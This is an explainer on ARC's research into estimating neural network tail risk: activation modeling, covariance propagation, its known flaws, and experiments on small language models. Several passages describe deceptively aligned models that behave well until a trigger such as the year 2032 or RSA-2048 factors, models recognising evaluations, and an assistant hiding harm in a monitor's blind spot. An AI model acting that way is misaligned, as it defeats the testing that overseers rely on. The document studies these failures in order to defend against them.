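# Layer-by-layer activation modeling for estimating neural network tail risk

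## Rare failures and the problem of estimating their probability

Layer-by-layer activation modeling is a method for estimating how often a neural network produces a rare, harmful output without finding an input that causes it. The method fits a simple probability distribution to the numbers inside the network, updates that distribution one layer at a time, and uses the distribution at the last layer to estimate the probability of harm. Mark Xu described the method in September 2024 in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a post for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), and called the framework fundamentally flawed in the same post. ARC is a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research on how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. The problem that led Xu to the method remains open for trained models of realistic size.

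### Layers, activations and distributions

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another in stages called layers. In the standard design, as defined in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(t) = max(t, 0), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given input. Training adjusts the weights. Without ReLU or another nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute nothing more than a single layer of weighted sums plus constants.

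An input distribution assigns a probability to every possible input, such as every sequence of ten words drawn at random from an English dictionary. Random inputs make the activations random too, so each layer has its own distribution, determined by the input distribution and the weights. The simplest useful model of a layer's distribution is a Gaussian. For a single activation, this is the bell curve, which is fully determined by its mean and variance. For several activations, the multivariate Gaussian has a list of means and a covariance matrix, a square table whose entry in row i and column j measures how much activations i and j vary together, with the variances on the diagonal. A layer of 1,000 activations needs 1,000 means and 500,500 distinct covariance matrix entries. Two activations with zero covariance are independent if their joint distribution is Gaussian, but may be dependent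 otherwise.

### What sampling cannot tell

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC formalized the problem as low probability estimation in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). Given a model M, an input distribution D and a yes-or-no property C of the model's output, the task is to efficiently estimate the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D, even when random sampling cannot measure it. Here C is a catastrophe detector, which returns 1 if the output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. C must be formally defined, but it can be complex. For example, Wu and Hilton suggest that "M writes buggy code" could mean that GPT-4, when asked whether the code contains bugs, ends its answer with "YES".

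Ordinary sampling runs M on n random inputs and divides the number of catastrophes by n. This works if the true probability p is well above 1/n, but if p is well below 1/n, the count is almost always zero. In *Low Probability Estimation*, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi considers 10,000 runs and two possible values of p, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a trillion. The chance of seeing no catastrophe is (1 − p)^n, which is about 90% for the larger value and practically 100% for the smaller. Seeing none shifts the odds between the two values by a factor of only 1.1, although they differ by a factor of ten million. More computing power lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) point out in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* that telling 2^-256 from 2^-512 would take about 2^256 samples.

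If n tests produce no failures, the failure probability p is below roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. After a billion clean tests, p is probably below three in a billion, but over a trillion queries that bound still allows 3,000 catastrophes. Wu and Hilton give a second reason to care about such small probabilities. The inputs a system meets in use can differ from those in training (distribution shift), and an output that almost never occurred in training may then become common, especially if someone chooses the inputs deliberately.

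### The engineering assistant

Xu's running example is a powerful AI engineering assistant that takes a user's project description x and suggests an action M(x). Xu reserves the word "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur, such as suggesting an action that results in a doomsday device, and does not apply it to a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian.

The usual remedy is adversarial training. A red team of people or programs searches for project descriptions that make the assistant behave catastrophically, and the developers train the assistant until those descriptions no longer do. This fixes only the failures the team finds. Users may bring projects nobody tried, or search harder than the red team did, as they do when they jailbreak a new chatbot soon after release. Successful training also makes the remaining failures rarer, so finding each one takes more searching. Xu proposes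 treating the red team's procedure for generating project descriptions as a distribution D, then estimating how likely it is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it never has.

The assistant may also undermine the test. A deceptively aligned system has harmful aims but behaves well in training so that it can act on them later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's work, imagines a model that checks every input for signs of the current year and behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032. A tester can change the dates on some newspaper articles, but other details may reveal the forgery. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems already recognise evaluations, and that a system that wanted to be widely deployed would do whatever made it look aligned in every evaluation.

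A deceptive assistant can misjudge whether an input is a test or a real opportunity. Suppose it mistakes a test for a real opportunity once in a trillion inputs. No red team will see this happen, but the probability of catastrophe is about 10^-12. A benign assistant would have to stumble on a complicated harmful plan by accident, which should be far rarer. Xu concludes that the estimate can be crude, as long as it reflects the existence of conditions under which the model would deliberately do harm. To create such conditions, Hilton randomises details that a tester cannot fake convincingly, such as the president's name, until some tiny part of D looks genuine to the model, without anyone having to know which part.

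### Multiplying small probabilities

The probability of an event nobody has observed has to be estimated from the structure of the network. Xu supposes that C represents each action as a point in space and flags it only if it lies too far out in 20 particular directions at once. Xu also supposes that for each direction, researchers have identified a feature of M, a pattern in its activations, that pushes the action that way. Each feature is active on 1 input in 100, so it would be active on about 100 of 10,000 samples, which is enough to measure its rate. If the features are independent, all 20 are active together with probability (1/100)^20 = 10^-40.

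The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on assuming that the features are independent. The samples establish only the 20 separate rates, which are also consistent with very different answers. If the features always occurred together, the probability would be 1/100, which is 38 orders of magnitude higher, and if any two of them could never occur together, it would be zero.

Christiano and colleagues call the rule behind the multiplication the presumption of independence. Given the probabilities of A and B and no information on how they are related, it estimates the probability of both as the product, to be revised if a connection is found. Their main example is from number theory. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives about N/(ln N)^2 pairs x and x + 2 that are both prime, and known corrections raise that figure by only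 about 30%. The same reasoning gives just as many prime pairs x and x + 1, which is far too many, because one of the two numbers is always even. The error is harder to see in the same paper's example of a small logic circuit, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two earlier gates is on. Each gate is on with probability 3/8, so assuming independence gives a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1, but the gates share an input and the true value is 16/64.

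The presumption can also succeed where search fails. SHA-256 is a scrambling function that turns any input into 256 bits, and nobody can feasibly find an input that yields a chosen output. A red team would therefore fail to find such an input for a model that computes SHA-256, but Wu and Hilton note that the probability of a particular output is easy to estimate. Treating the bits as random gives 2^-256. This case is favourable because hash functions are designed to destroy correlations, whereas training a network creates them.

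### Objections

This approach needs the detector C, and Xu admits that ARC does not know how to build a good one. The default plan is for a weaker, trusted AI to inspect the assistant's suggestions. It would have more time to think, could question the assistant and run experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. Such a detector will miss some catastrophes. If it has even a small chance of recognising each one, a deceptive assistant will still show a higher rate of detected catastrophes than a benign one, but if the assistant knows of a blind spot in the detector, it can confine its harm to that blind spot and avoid detection. False alarms are also a problem. Harmless actions can confuse the detector, much as pictures subtly altered by an attacker fool image classifiers, and if these actions occur more often than a deceptive system's harmful ones, the estimate cannot distinguish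 that system from a benign one. Wu and Hilton would define catastrophe so strictly that no model could meet the definition by accident. Xu hopes eventually to distinguish actions that look benign because they are benign from actions that the assistant chose because they look benign. ARC sensibly chose to work on estimators first, because it thought that search more likely to fail than the search for a worthwhile C, but this order of work does not address the blind spot.

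Monitoring outputs and blocking the dangerous ones works only if there is a safe action to take instead, and in a high-stakes situation there may not be one.

The choice of the input distribution D causes more trouble. Matolcsi imagines an AI that misbehaves on prompts that are extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, where each property appears twice in 10,000 samples. If the properties were independent, all three would occur together with probability (2/10,000)^3, or 8 in a trillion. But they may well be correlated in what people actually write, and studying the network's weights may not reveal that correlation, because it depends on people. The estimate is therefore a weak forecast of failures in deployment. The choice of D is less demanding if the estimate is used as a training signal, where an adversary looks for distributions on which the estimate is high and training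 pushes it down. Matolcsi finds a simple form of this version promising.

The adversary has to construct those distributions. Xu suggests adding noise to the training inputs, or having other AI systems generate realistic variations. At the extreme, a uniform distribution over all possible inputs is certain to include the catastrophic ones, but most of its inputs are unlike anything a user would send. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks real, and repeats an old example of Christiano's in which even a good description would not help. In the example, an AI behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published number too large for anyone to factor yet. The AI can check the factors by multiplying them, so it never mistakes a test for the real thing, which is the kind of error that the case for catching deception relies on.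 Any D that testers write down beforehand also gives the right factors an astronomically small probability. Xu concedes that the method would miss such triggers, and answers that the estimate must account for whatever the AI itself knows about the inputs it will meet. According to Matolcsi, nobody has proposed a way to do that.

Computational complexity also limits estimation. Accurate estimation for arbitrary functions is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves all such problems. A standard example is a 3-CNF formula, a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause holds if at least one of up to three conditions is met, where a condition has the form "this variable is true" or "this variable is false". In the worst case, it is hard to determine whether any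 assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, or even to approximate the number of assignments that do. Similar problems are hard even for small networks. Bournez and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output is NP-complete with only four neurons per layer and a single number between 0 and 1 as input. With three neurons per layer, on a suitable discrete set of inputs, counting the inputs that give zero is as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

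ARC's answer is to settle for a reasonable guess. A clause on three different variables fails for one of their eight settings, so a random assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. For C clauses (C now being a number, not the detector) the presumption of independence gives (7/8)^C, and if no two clauses share a variable that is exact. A hundred such clauses give about 1.6 in a million, and a thousand about 10^-58, with no search at all. When clauses do share variables the guess drifts. Xu gives this formula on five variables:

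(x1 or not x3 or x4) and (not x2 or x3 or not x5) and (x2 or not x4 or x5)

The formula has 32 possible assignments, and 20 of them satisfy it, a probability of 0.625. Treating the clauses as independent gives (7/8)^3, or about 0.67. This estimate is too high because every two clauses share a variable that is negated in one and not in the other. No assignment can therefore fail two clauses at once, so the failures rule out more assignments than independent failures would. Noticing structure can change the estimate much more. If one variable appears unnegated in 20 clauses, setting it to true satisfies all 20, and accounting for this raises the naive estimate about sevenfold.

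Suppose an AI acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a particular formula F. If F arose at random, (7/8)^C is the exact average probability of catastrophe over all the formulas that could have arisen, and it is hard to see how to make a better guess. If training selected F because many inputs satisfy it, the same guess could be disastrously low. But in that case the training process contained, in some form, the information that F was special. Xu takes this as an existence proof that a process using no more compute than training can contain the relevant information. Xu hopes to run a second process alongside training that starts from the estimate for a random network and updates it with all the information training adds.

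That would avoid the hardness results, which concern arbitrary formulas and networks, but it is also the least definite part of the case. Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to define what it means for an estimate to reflect as much knowledge as the training process does, and still could not explain it. Christiano gives a less than 50% chance that explaining a network's behaviour is not much harder than training it, and about a 10% chance that ARC reaches its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI overtakes its researchers.

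## Passing a distribution through the layers, and what is lost

Layer-by-layer activation modeling treats the model M and the catastrophe detector C as a single network. Xu assumes that C is a neural network, so running M and then C means applying a chain of functions f_0, f_1, ..., f_(n−1), each mapping one layer to the next. An input x_0 becomes x_1 = f_0(x_0), then x_2 = f_1(x_1), and so on up to x_n, which is C's output of 1 or 0. The goal is to estimate the probability that x_n = 1 when x_0 is drawn from D. For a large network, the exact distributions of the later x_i are too complicated to write down, so the method approximates each in turn.

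### The procedure

For each layer, the user chooses a family of distributions simple enough to store and calculate with, such as the multivariate Gaussians. The user also needs an update rule that takes the approximation P_i for layer i and returns a member P_(i+1) of the next layer's family. Starting from P_0 = D, the user applies the rule until reaching P_n. The estimate is the probability that P_n assigns to the outcome 1.

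Wu (2025), in *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, splits the update into two operations. The first pushes P_i through f_i exactly. The second, called projection, replaces the result with the closest member of the chosen family. All of the error comes from projection, since the final answer would be exact without it.

Xu's simplest example needs no projection. Suppose D is a list of 10,000 inputs with a probability for each. Applying f_0 to every input gives a list of 10,000 activation vectors with the same probabilities, and repeating this for each layer gives the exact probability of catastrophe under D. But this is the same as running the model on 10,000 examples. If the red team cannot find a catastrophic input, the list will not contain one and the estimate will be zero. The method can do better than testing only if the distributions in the family give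 some probability to inputs that nobody has tried.

### Gaussian activations

A multivariate Gaussian, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, does this. Its parameters can be updated exactly for a layer's weighted sums and any constants the layer adds. If W is the matrix of weights, the weighted sums turn a Gaussian with parameters (μ, Σ) into one with parameters (Wμ, WΣWᵀ), where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped. Added constants shift the means and leave the covariances unchanged.

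ReLU is harder. An activation with a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1) is negative half the time, so after ReLU it is exactly zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise follows the right half of the bell curve. No Gaussian has this shape, and choosing the closest one requires a measure of closeness. Xu uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution Q from a distribution P:

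KL(P‖Q) = E[log(P(x)/Q(x))], with x drawn from P.

This is the average, over draws from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable x is under P than under Q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Only one part of it depends on Q, the average of −log Q(x), which is called the cross-entropy. When Q is Gaussian, log Q(x) is a quadratic function of x, so its average depends only on the means and covariances of P. The best Q is the Gaussian that has the same means and covariances as P, and choosing it is called moment matching. (Because of the spike at zero after ReLU, the KL divergence is strictly infinite for every Gaussian, but minimizing the cross-entropy still gives this answer.)

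*Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives simple formulas for the means and variances after ReLU. If an activation has mean μ and standard deviation σ before ReLU, its mean afterwards is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) and the mean of its square is (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z. The covariance of two activations after ReLU also depends on how often both are positive, which requires calculating a two-dimensional integral. Wu suggests doing this numerically. Applying ReLU to one activation at a time and refitting the Gaussian after each would need only the simpler formulas, but is probably less accurate.

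Thompson and McCrory derived the covariance in terms of standard one- and two-dimensional Gaussian integrals. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, did the same for several other nonlinear functions and for layers that add their input back to their output. Their formulas do not cover the softmax in attention, the mechanism language models use to combine information from different words, so applying them to a language model would require a further approximation.

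The Gaussian version is the same algorithm as covariance propagation, which Christiano and colleagues described in 2022 for circuits that add and multiply numbers. They started with a cruder method that tracks only means and treats all quantities as independent. If z is a standard Gaussian, that method estimates the mean of z × z as 0 × 0 = 0, although the true value is 1. Tracking covariances corrects this, because the mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. The covariance of a product with a third quantity depends on how all three interact, so they assume that the three are jointly Gaussian. They justify this by noting that, of all distributions with given means and covariances, the Gaussian has the greatest entropy and so involves the fewest extra assumptions. On small random circuits and shallow networks, they often found the results much more reasonable than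 with means alone. However, they could not prove any general advantage, and it is easy to construct circuits on which the method does worse than a default guess.

Some faster methods drop the covariances and keep only the variances, which can cause large errors. In an example from Kuang and Lin, one layer copies a standard Gaussian input m times and the next layer averages the copies. The output equals the input, so its variance is 1, but treating the copies as independent gives a variance of 1/m.

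Xu would use the Gaussian version in training by searching for the μ_0 and Σ_0 with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe, then adjusting M to lower that estimate. A commenter on Xu's post noted the similarity to interval propagation, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each activation could take. Interval propagation gives guarantees, but the intervals widen quickly from layer to layer until they provide very little information. Xu replied that the Gaussian method is meant to give a best guess and not a guarantee, so its distributions need not widen in this way. Xu also acknowledged that it is hard to know whether a best guess is reasonable, especially after training against it.

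### Exact means and variances, wrong tails

For a network with one hidden layer and a Gaussian input, moment matching gives the exact mean and variance of the output. A Gaussian with that mean and variance can still badly underestimate the probability of a rare event, as a small example calculated for this reference shows. Let x1 and x2 be independent standard Gaussians, let the output be ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), and call an output above 5 a "catastrophe". By the formulas above, each ReLU has mean φ(0) = 0.399 and variance 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341, so the output has mean 0.798 and variance 0.682. A Gaussian with these values exceeds 5 with probability about 1.8 × 10^-7. The true probability is about 2.0 × 10^-4, roughly a thousand times higher.

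The reason is that three times out of four at least one of the inputs is negative and contributes nothing, which keeps the overall variance low. An output above 5 almost always requires both inputs to be positive. The output is then simply x1 + x2, which has a standard deviation of 1.41, compared with 0.83 for the matched Gaussian. The error grows as the event becomes rarer:

| Output above | Matched Gaussian | True probability |
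|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.018 |
| 5 | 1.8 × 10^-7 | 2.0 × 10^-4 |
| 7 | 2.9 × 10^-14 | 3.7 × 10^-7 |

Wu gives ReLU(x − 10), where x is a standard Gaussian, as an example where covariance propagation should beat sampling, because no feasible number of samples would distinguish this network from one that always outputs zero. The output exceeds 1 when x is above 11, which has a probability of about 1.9 × 10^-28. Covariance propagation gives the correct probability if it stops just before the ReLU. If it also fits a Gaussian to the ReLU's output, that Gaussian has a standard deviation of about 4 × 10^-13. An output of 1 is then more than two trillion standard deviations from the mean, so the estimated probability of exceeding 1 is effectively zero.

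The method can also overestimate tail probabilities. In one of Kuang and Lin's examples, a hidden value is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the next layer responds only if that value is above 3, which never happens. But a Gaussian with the same mean and variance, both 1, is above 3 about 2.3% of the time.

Kuang and Lin also tested moment matching on 36 random networks with more than one hidden layer, each at three levels of input variance. At the highest level, the median KL divergences of three common alternatives were between about 33 and 2,000 times that of exact moment matching. They measured divergence from a Gaussian with the true mean and covariance, so these figures reflect errors in the mean and covariance but not in the tails. Their error bound covers averages of smooth functions of the output when the input varies little, so it does not apply to a catastrophe detector, which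 jumps from 0 to 1.

### Independent linear features

A Gaussian is also a poor model of a feature that is absent from 99 inputs in 100 and strongly active on the other one. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson (2024), in *Analytically Learning Variational Auto-Encoders*, worked out a version with a more flexible family of distributions, which describes each layer by a set of feature vectors v_1, ..., v_m and a distribution of how strongly each feature is active. A sample of activations from the model is a_1v_1 + ... + a_mv_m plus a little Gaussian noise, where each strength a_j is drawn independently. Like Xu's calculation with 20 features, this applies the presumption of independence to features instead of single activations.

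Researchers already look for such features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A sparse autoencoder trains on activations recorded while the model runs on many inputs. Training minimizes a loss that combines the reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features. If none of those inputs is catastrophic, learning a feature that appears only on catastrophic inputs would not reduce the loss.

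Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson's version has a very similar loss, but calculates it from the previous layer's model and the network's weights instead of from recorded activations. It uses the features of layer i to find those of layer i + 1, whereas ordinary sparse autoencoders usually learn each layer's features separately. The loss is an upper bound on the cross-entropy between the new model and the distribution obtained by pushing the previous layer's model through f_i.

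Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson make this calculation possible by allowing each step only one nonlinear operation, applied to a single weighted sum of the activations. The loss then splits into terms that each involve only a few such sums. Because the features are independent, a computer can find the distribution of a sum by combining the features' distributions one at a time on a fine grid. They prove that the total time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and features if a few parameters are enough to infer each feature's strength from the activations.

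They describe several drawbacks of the method. Many distributions are not close to a sum of independent features. A real layer with 1,000 neurons takes 1,000 of these steps, with a new approximation at each, and they expect the accumulated error to be unacceptable. A good fit at every step does not guarantee a good fit at the end, because P_1 can be close to P_2, and P_2 to P_3, without any useful limit on the distance from P_1 to P_3. Even if f_i leaves the activations unchanged and the model of layer i is perfect, the method may return a different distribution for layer i + 1, for example when two on-off features have vectors that point in nearly the same direction.

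Avoiding samples also does not make the loss sensitive to rare events. The KL divergence is an average weighted by probability, so an error in the probability of a very rare event barely changes it. Suppose a feature that Xu calls "lethality" is active with probability 10^-12 and the model assigns it a probability of 10^-20, which is too low by a factor of 100 million. The error adds only about 2 × 10^-11 to the KL divergence. Modeling an ordinary feature as active 49% of the time when the true figure is 50% adds about 2 × 10^-4, ten million times more. If the model can represent only a limited number of features, training will use them for ordinary behaviour. Xu wants to replace the KL divergence with a loss that is sensitive to differences that affect the probability of catastrophe, but nobody at ARC had defined one. Christiano, Matolcsi and Robinson call this one of the most important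 open questions in their work.

### Repeated computations

Xu considers two other flaws fundamental, and a better loss would fix neither. The first is that a model of one layer's activations does not record how the network computed them. Thomas Read's example uses a pseudorandom function h, which returns 1 on half of all inputs and 0 on the rest, in a pattern too complicated for the activation model to capture. The network has two layers:

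- The first layer takes x and outputs the pair (x, h(x)).
- The second layer takes a pair (x, y), computes h(x) again, and outputs 1 if the result equals y.

Since y is h(x), the network always outputs 1. Layer-by-layer modeling cannot capture any relationship between x and h(x), so after the first layer it models y as a fair coin flip that is independent of x. At the second layer, it has to model the newly computed h(x) as another fair coin flip. Two independent flips agree half the time, so the estimated probability of outputting 1 is 0.5.

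Tracking covariances does not help, because a pseudorandom h(x) has practically no covariance with x. More generally, the method makes an approximation at every layer and implicitly assumes that the errors are unrelated, which is false when two layers do related computations.

A factor-of-two error would not matter much on its own, but such errors can multiply. A commenter on Xu's post supposed that the AI waiting for the factors of RSA-2048 runs N separate checks to avoid being fooled. When the factors are real, all N checks pass together. A method that misses this common cause multiplies N small probabilities and underestimates the risk by a factor that grows exponentially with N. The commenter expects this pattern to be common, since networks often combine many pieces of evidence that have a single cause. Missed correlations can also make the estimate too high. For example, a model might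 invent fake bioweapon instructions for a science fiction story but never give real ones, and an estimator that cannot distinguish the two would predict a danger that does not exist.

In Read's example, an apparent remedy is for the estimator to detect that both layers compute h(x), represent h(x) by a single coin flip, and use the result in both places. It would then correctly predict that the output is always 1. Xu infers that the method must model the activations of all layers together instead of one layer at a time.

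### Inconsistent activations

Eric Neyman's argument, the basis of the second flaw, shows that a joint model of all layers has its own problem. Such a model gives probabilities to complete sets of activations, from the first layer to the last. Some of these sets are inconsistent, meaning that no input would produce them. The model either gives these inconsistent sets some probability or gives them none.

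Suppose the activation model gives some probability to activations that never occur in a real run. The network might check that two results agree, as the second layer does in Read's example. The results always agree in a real run, but the model would predict that the check sometimes fails. If the network did something catastrophic only after a failed check, the estimate could be almost anything, even though the true probability of catastrophe would be zero.

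Suppose instead that the model allows only consistent sets. Each set comes from a real input, so the model is effectively a distribution over inputs, and its estimate is the exact probability of catastrophe under that distribution. The estimate can therefore be above zero only if the distribution includes a catastrophic input, so the method again requires searching for such inputs, as in the example with the list of 10,000.

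Neyman's example shows what is lost. In it, f is a random function from a collection in which half the functions return 0 on all N possible inputs and the other half return 1 on exactly one. It is computationally hard to tell which kind f is. (Xu thinks a suitable collection of 3-CNF formulas would behave like this.) The probability that f returns 1 on a random input is 0 for the first kind and 1/N for the second, so a reasonable estimate is the average, 1/(2N). A consistent model cannot generally give this estimate, because any estimate above 0 would require it to include the one input on which f returns 1, and finding that input would solve the hard problem of telling which kind f is. The model therefore has to answer 0 for nearly every function, including those that return 1 somewhere.

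### Estimates without a distribution

Xu suggests resolving the dilemma by no longer requiring a probability distribution over activations. The estimator could track only moments, which are averages such as the mean of x, x² or xy, and calculate its answer from them. It would be acceptable if no distribution could have all of these moments, as long as nobody could point to a particular contradiction among them. The estimator could then produce estimates such as 1/(2N), and a simple consistency check would not mislead it.

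Keeping moments free of obvious contradictions is difficult. Christiano and colleagues consider three quantities X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where X and Y have covariance 0.9 and so do Y and Z. If nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z, the presumption of independence sets it to 0. The mean of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then −1.2, which is impossible because a square is never negative. The missing covariance must be at least 0.62. Tracking every covariance prevents this error with a manageable amount of computation, but similar contradictions arise among averages of products of more than two quantities, and Christiano and colleagues know of no way to fix those without an exponential increase in computation. Replacing negative answers with zero would hide the contradiction and discard the information behind the estimate. Xu points to the sum-of-squares algorithm as an example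 of what a solution might look like. It works with moments that need not belong to any distribution, but requires that the averages of squares, up to a chosen degree of complexity, not be negative.

Modeling all layers together also takes a lot of compute. The commenter who raised interval propagation noted that tracking correlations between every pair of layers would take at least about as much compute as training M, and probably far more, because the detector C may be a model that reasons at length and so adds many more layers than M has. Xu answered that the estimator should track only the correlations that training selected and treat the rest as random, since the network's behaviour should not depend on the exact values of correlations that training did not control. Nobody has shown how to separate the two kinds in a trained network. The commenter who worried about missed correlations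 doubted that the whole plan would work. Xu agreed that it was not very likely to, and was open to learning parts of the estimate from data instead.

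## Wu and Hilton's experiments on small language models

In October 2024, a month after Xu's post, Wu and Hilton published the first empirical test of related ideas, later presented at ICLR 2025. They compared two approaches to low probability estimation on small language models. Importance sampling searches for inputs that cause the rare output. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the network's activations and estimates the probability from the distribution's tail. Wu and Hilton fitted distributions only to the final activations or the outputs, using samples from real runs. They did not carry a distribution from one layer to the next, so their experiments do not test Xu's method itself.

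### The benchmark

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. Wu and Hilton always took the token with the highest logit as the output (sampling at temperature 0), so all the randomness comes from the input distribution D. They estimated the probability that the model outputs a particular target token t.

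The three models are transformers, the usual design for language models, with one, two and four layers. Each has a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens and represents each input token with 512 activations. The eight input distributions produce sequences of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token drawn independently of the others. For example, one produces random hexadecimal characters, and others produce English words, Spanish words or fragments of Python code at their usual frequencies but in random order.

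To measure the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens at random from those with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. For hexadecimal text, the two larger models had only 159 and 135 such tokens, so Wu and Hilton used all of them. Each estimation method had a budget of roughly 2^16 (65,536) model calls. With that many random inputs, ordinary sampling would have less than a 1% chance of finding a token of probability 10^-7.

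### Searching for inputs

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, chosen to make the target token common, and then corrects for the change. If p(x) is the probability of input x under D, then

Pr[M(x) = t] = E[(p(x)/q(x)) · 1(M(x) = t)], with x drawn from q on the right-hand side,

where 1(M(x) = t) is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model outputs t only if the input begins with two particular words, each of which has probability 1/1,000 under D. The true probability is one in a million. If q gives each word a probability of 1/2, a quarter of the samples produce t. Each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5)², or four in a million, so the average over all samples is again one in a million.

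The difficulty is finding a good q. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) keeps the tokens independent but changes their probabilities at each position. It uses the gradient of t's logit, which approximates how much that logit would change if a given token took a given position. If s_i(v) is the average gradient for token v at position i, and p_i(v) is the token's original probability there, the new probability is

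q_i(v) ∝ p_i(v) · exp(s_i(v)/T),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and a smaller constant T makes q favour helpful tokens more strongly. The averages depend on q, and q depends on the averages, so ITGIS starts from D and improves both in turn. It draws 256 inputs, updates the averages, recalculates q, and repeats this 256 times. The final estimate is the mean of the estimates from all the batches.

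ITGIS can miss combinations of tokens. If t's logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same, adjusting each position separately cannot capture this. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores whole inputs:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(M_t(x)/T),

where M_t(x) is the logit of t. There are far too many inputs to calculate q for all of them, so MHIS takes a random walk from input to input. At each step it picks a position, uses the gradient to propose a replacement token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that makes the walk visit inputs in proportion to q in the long run. Wu and Hilton adapted the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks. They discarded the first third of each walk, which still depends on the starting point.

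### Recombining activations

ITGIS and MHIS both return zero if they find no input that produces t. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can give a positive estimate without one. It has five steps:

1. Run the model on n = 2^16 random inputs and record the 512 activations from which the model calculates its logits.
2. Rescale these activations so that every direction has a variance of 1 and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. This is called whitening.
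3. Find the shortest whitened vector that would make the model output t. If the activations were Gaussian, this would be the likeliest way to produce t.
4. Split each sample into a part a, which lies along that vector's direction, and a part b, which contains everything else.
5. Combine every a with every b to make n² synthetic samples, and report the fraction that produce t.

QLD does not have to try all 4.3 billion combinations one by one, because for each b, the values of a that produce t form a single interval. A computer can sort the values of a and look up how many fall inside that interval. The same 65,536 runs work for every target token, while ITGIS and MHIS need a new search for each.

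QLD applies the presumption of independence once, to a and b. Whitening makes them uncorrelated, but they may still be dependent, and any dependence biases the estimate. The gain over ordinary sampling depends on how evenly the two parts contribute to the event. If they contribute equally and the event has probability p, QLD needs roughly p^(-1/2) samples, compared with 1/p for ordinary sampling. For a probability of 10^-8, that means roughly 10,000 samples instead of 100 million. If the event depends on a alone, recombining doesn't help, because it creates no new values of a.

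Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simpler baseline. It measures how far t's logit falls below the highest logit in each sample, fits a Gaussian to these differences, and estimates the probability that the difference is zero. In practice, Wu and Hilton used a similar formula with four adjustable constants, which they fitted to the known probabilities.

### Scoring and results

The score is the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

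r − ln r − 1.

The loss is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on r, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, so errors on the rarest tokens count as much as errors on common ones. It also penalizes underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. For a true probability of 10^-8, an estimate of 10^-6 gives r = 0.01 and a loss of about 3.6, while an estimate of 10^-10 gives r = 100 and a loss of about 94. Someone unsure of the true probability minimizes the expected loss by reporting the mean of the values they consider possible.

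An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton replaced each estimate x with ax^c + b, choosing a, b and c separately for each method, model and input distribution to minimize the loss. They scored each token using constants fitted to the other tokens. For comparison, they also scored the best single constant, which represents ordinary sampling because ordinary sampling would return zero for nearly every token. The average losses over the eight distributions were as follows (lower is better):

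| Model | Best constant | GLD | QLD | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Both importance sampling methods beat QLD at every model size, and GLD was barely better than a constant estimate. Even the best method was imprecise. Its loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if every estimate were 11 times too high. QLD's loss of 2.16 corresponds to estimates 23 times too high, and the constant's loss of 2.62 to estimates 36 times too high.

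ITGIS did best on the one-layer model and MHIS on the four-layer model. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are further from linear and respond more to combinations of tokens. QLD's advantage over a constant estimate shrank from 0.80 with one layer to 0.46 with four.

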